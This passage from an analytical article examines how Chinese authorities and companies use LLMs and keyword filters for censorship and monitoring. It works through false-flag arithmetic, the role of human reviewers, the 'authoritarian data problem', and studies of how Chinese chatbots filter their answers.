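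An LLM has a better chance because it processes the whole post and has been trained on a lot of text about politics. If the prompt includes an instruction to look for veiled comments on current leaders, as ForkLog reports the exposed prompt does, the model could connect the ten years, the key and the applause. It could also treat the post as a story about village life and label it "culture". A model sensitive enough to flag this post would probably also flag a few posts about village clocks that really are broken.

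Real censorship orders can be just as hard to carry out with a keyword list. In August 2023, according to Batke and Edelson, the authorities told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including lyrics, hashtags and merchandise, except content that criticised the band. A filter that blocks the band's name would also remove the criticism, whereas an LLM could make the exception with one extra sentence in its prompt.

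Xiao Qiang of Berkeley seems to have had this kind of improvement in mind when he told TechCrunch that the state could control information with much greater "efficiency and granularity" if it had a model trained to follow instructions like these. The exposed prompt is cheap to run, which supports the claim about efficiency. Greater granularity is plausible too, but the dataset's 38 subject categories make little use of it, since they don't distinguish a band's critics from its fans.

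Keyword filters still cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time, and a censor can add a new word in a minute. A sensible engineer would probably use keywords for the obvious cases and an LLM for the rest.

### How many flags would be wrong

No accuracy figure for the exposed system is public, and the China Media Project's few trials of the prompt can't show how often it assigns the right category. The closest published test is of a different system. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) ran several real-world datasets through an automated censorship product from a leading Chinese internet company and found a "notable gap" between its decisions and those of human censors. They considered the product's main strength to be categorising information and profiling users on a large scale, which is closer to what the exposed prompt does than to deciding what to delete.

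Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when sensitive posts are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 10,000 of them sensitive, with a model that catches 95 percent of the sensitive posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 9,500 posts correctly and 49,500 incorrectly, because harmless posts outnumber sensitive ones 99 to 1. Only about 16 percent of the flags would be correct, and 500 sensitive posts would still get through.

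The table compares this example with three others. All the rates are hypothetical.

| One million posts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sensitive; model catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Same posts, stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Same posts, better model: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
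| 20% sensitive; model catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but lets 2,000 sensitive posts through instead of 500. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A government that flags too much angers harmless people and overwhelms its staff with alerts, but one that flags too little misses real opposition. They argue that neither better AI nor more processing power can remove the dilemma, because the events being detected are rare.

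That claim is too strong for censorship of posts. The number of false alarms depends partly on the rate of false flags, which a better model can lower, as the third row shows. The argument works better for its main example, the search for dissidents. If only ten people in a million are real threats, a system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms for at most ten correct ones.

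The last row is probably the most relevant to the exposed prompt, because news about politics, social problems and the military isn't rare. If those subjects made up a fifth of the articles, most of the flags would be correct even at the first row's error rates. It would be harder to pick out only the few of those articles that are actually dangerous to a client.

How much a false flag matters depends on what happens to the flagged post. Batke and Edelson report that frontline reviewers at one search engine each check more than 10,000 items a day. At 10,000 a day, 100 reviewers would need a full day to check a million posts, while six could check the 59,000 flagged posts in the first row. The model would therefore cut the reviewers' work by 94 percent, even with about five in six of its flags wrong.

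It would be much worse at deleting posts by itself, because it would remove 49,500 harmless ones. HRIC (2026), a digital rights report by the group Human Rights in China, describes an essay by a WeChat blogger who could not see why the automated system had flagged innocuous comments. The report also mentions a video of a ceremony for the Communist Party's 105th anniversary that Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked for a "suspected violation of national policies and regulations".

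### The people who still check

The most detailed account of how Chinese companies divide censorship work between machines and people is *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. From procurement documents, company filings, job postings and tests of LLMs, Ryan, Allen and colleagues conclude that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship but still depends on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the report.

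ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu sell moderation tools to smaller companies, which also have to police their users. One of Baidu's two products screens text, images, audio and video. Depending on how likely a violation seems, it blocks an item, limits its reach or queues it for human review. The other product manages the reviewers. According to Ryan and colleagues, both use Baidu's ERNIE models, and customers can install the screening product on their own servers. Much of what that product looks for, such as pornography and advertising abuse, would concern moderators in any country.

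The evidence about human reviewers comes from a sample of about 100 job advertisements posted in 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen", a feel for news, a degree and basic computer skills, but little else. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $420 to $840). Many of the jobs also involved reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. Baidu says it uses reviewers' decisions to train its models.

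These advertisements are good evidence that companies still want human reviewers. They don't show how often a reviewer overrules the software, and a sample from a single year can't show whether demand for reviewers is falling. The claim that AI does much of the censorship work relies heavily on companies' descriptions of their own products, and the report doesn't measure AI's share.

Older evidence is even harder to apply to LLMs. Batke and Edelson cite an Open Technology Fund report that found no sign that technical advances had much effect on the hiring of censors, but the job advertisements it counted ran from 2015 to 2022, before Chinese companies released their chatbots to the public. The search engine worker, interviewed in 2024, was confident that people would always be necessary because "machines can only moderate obvious content", but he was talking about AI that blocked posts "through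 keyword filtering", and an LLM can do more than that. Ryan and colleagues themselves expect better technology to reduce the need for reviewers.

### The authoritarian data problem

A more fundamental objection is that censorship deprives AI of the examples it needs. Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes this "authoritarian data problem" in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, a general-audience essay for the Carnegie Endowment. People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so the censors collect few clear examples of dissent. A model trained on those examples gets worse at telling dissent from ordinary conversation.

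*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) discusses how censorship in one country affects AI in others, and how data from democracies helps authoritarian governments build repressive AI. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tests the argument with an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

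Law is more skeptical of foreign data. He notes that political discussion on Weibo differs from discussion on X or Facebook, and says that studies simulating the use of foreign data found it didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result if foreign data narrows the gap without closing it.

The problem is clearest in a classifier trained on posts that censors have removed or left alone. If people stop writing "the leader should resign", the training data contains few such sentences and the classifier learns little from them. During a crisis people suddenly write them again, along with new slogans, and the classifier has to label posts unlike most of its training data.

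An LLM can be given the censorship categories in a prompt, so nobody has to collect thousands of censored posts to teach it what "social problems" means. Its training text can also include foreign news, history books and political arguments from before a crackdown. The exposed prompt defines its categories by subject, and those subjects appear in state media as well as in criticism, so the model doesn't need examples of dissent to recognise an article about Taiwan. The authoritarian data problem, in its original form, therefore mostly doesn't apply to the exposed dataset.

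Some of the problem could return through the LLM's own training. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 Chinese standard under which providers of generative AI must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". A model that has never encountered an account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would have trouble recognising a joke about it. Developers can get around this, since the standard allows some of this material and a company could use a different model for monitoring than for its public chatbot. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data can't solve the problem. But a censor who prompts a model needs a different kind of data, and Yang's experiment on censorship data doesn't establish how well prompting works.

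Language models still have difficulty with new political expressions. In November 2022, protesters against China's COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. A model trained before then would probably not have treated a photograph of blank paper, or a post about buying some, as political. Someone would first have to notice what the paper meant. Censors using an LLM could then add a line to the prompt the same day, while those using a trained classifier would have to gather examples and retrain it.

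Accurate alerts are also of little use if the officials who receive them don't pass them on. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials distort data that affects their careers, and that machine learning is unlikely to fix this. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly expect local officials to suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and to inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

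### Filtering what chatbots answer

Censors can use an LLM as a tool to monitor what people post. Controlling what a chatbot tells people is a different job, because the LLM itself produces the text that its operator has to censor and is responsible for.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran, Xiao Qiang and colleagues examined this second job in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese information controls, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 in all. In March 2025 they asked each question five times on five services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service to see text that the service sent but then hid from the user.

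Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao only 14. These counts cover blocks by filters outside the model, but not refusals the model learned in training. The researchers chose questions likely to be censored, so the counts are a poor measure of how often ordinary users are blocked.

The services relied heavily on what Ablove and colleagues call "traditional, dated blocking strategies". Filters on users' questions were very consistent, and four of the services blocked the same questions in all five attempts. Filters on answers were less consistent. Services cut off or hid the answer to a particular question in 349 cases, but only 29 of these occurred in every attempt. This is partly because an LLM words its answer differently each time, so a forbidden phrase may or may not appear.

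Some of the results were absurd. When the researchers asked Qwen who led China, it sent an accurate answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it on the screen with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek also blocked its answers to the question.

Regulation helps explain why these advanced products still use old keyword filters. The China Media Project reports that companies registering a new model must submit a list of at least 10,000 unsafe keywords and update it at least once a week. A company may well have a more sophisticated filter, but it still needs the list. The study therefore shows only that these five companies were not relying entirely on LLMs for censorship in March 2025, not that LLMs are bad at classifying sensitive text.

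### Evidence of use since 2025

Newer sources show Chinese institutions building LLMs for monitoring, but none shows the exposed prompt in use. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because the small number of speakers gives companies little reason to invest. The state is instead funding a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that is developing models in all four languages. One of the laboratory's main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion, and its stated goal is a "prevention and control platform" that combines monitoring, early warning and decision-making. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan LLM to new servers. This suggests that the model already existed, but doesn't show what it was for.

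China has since given platforms more to police in these languages. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 requires them to delete and report content that undermines that unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), a prize-winning student essay published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that AI is weaker at this than many people assume. Its evidence includes a test in which models still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. A model that does this might be able to recognise hate speech in someone else's post, so the test is weaker evidence about monitoring posts than about controlling a chatbot's output.

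Two leaks document the human side of the system. In June 2025 Bang Xiao (2025), a journalist at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on more than 230 pages of leaked documents about how censors remove references to the Tiananmen massacre, including by using AI. A year later China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese material, released 718 censorship directives sent to the video platform LeTV. The directives tell the platform what to do with content, a part of the process missing from the exposed dataset. But Radio Free Asia (2026) dates them from 2 March 2017 to 10 March 2020, years before Chinese companies offered chatbots to the public, so they can't show what LLMs have changed.
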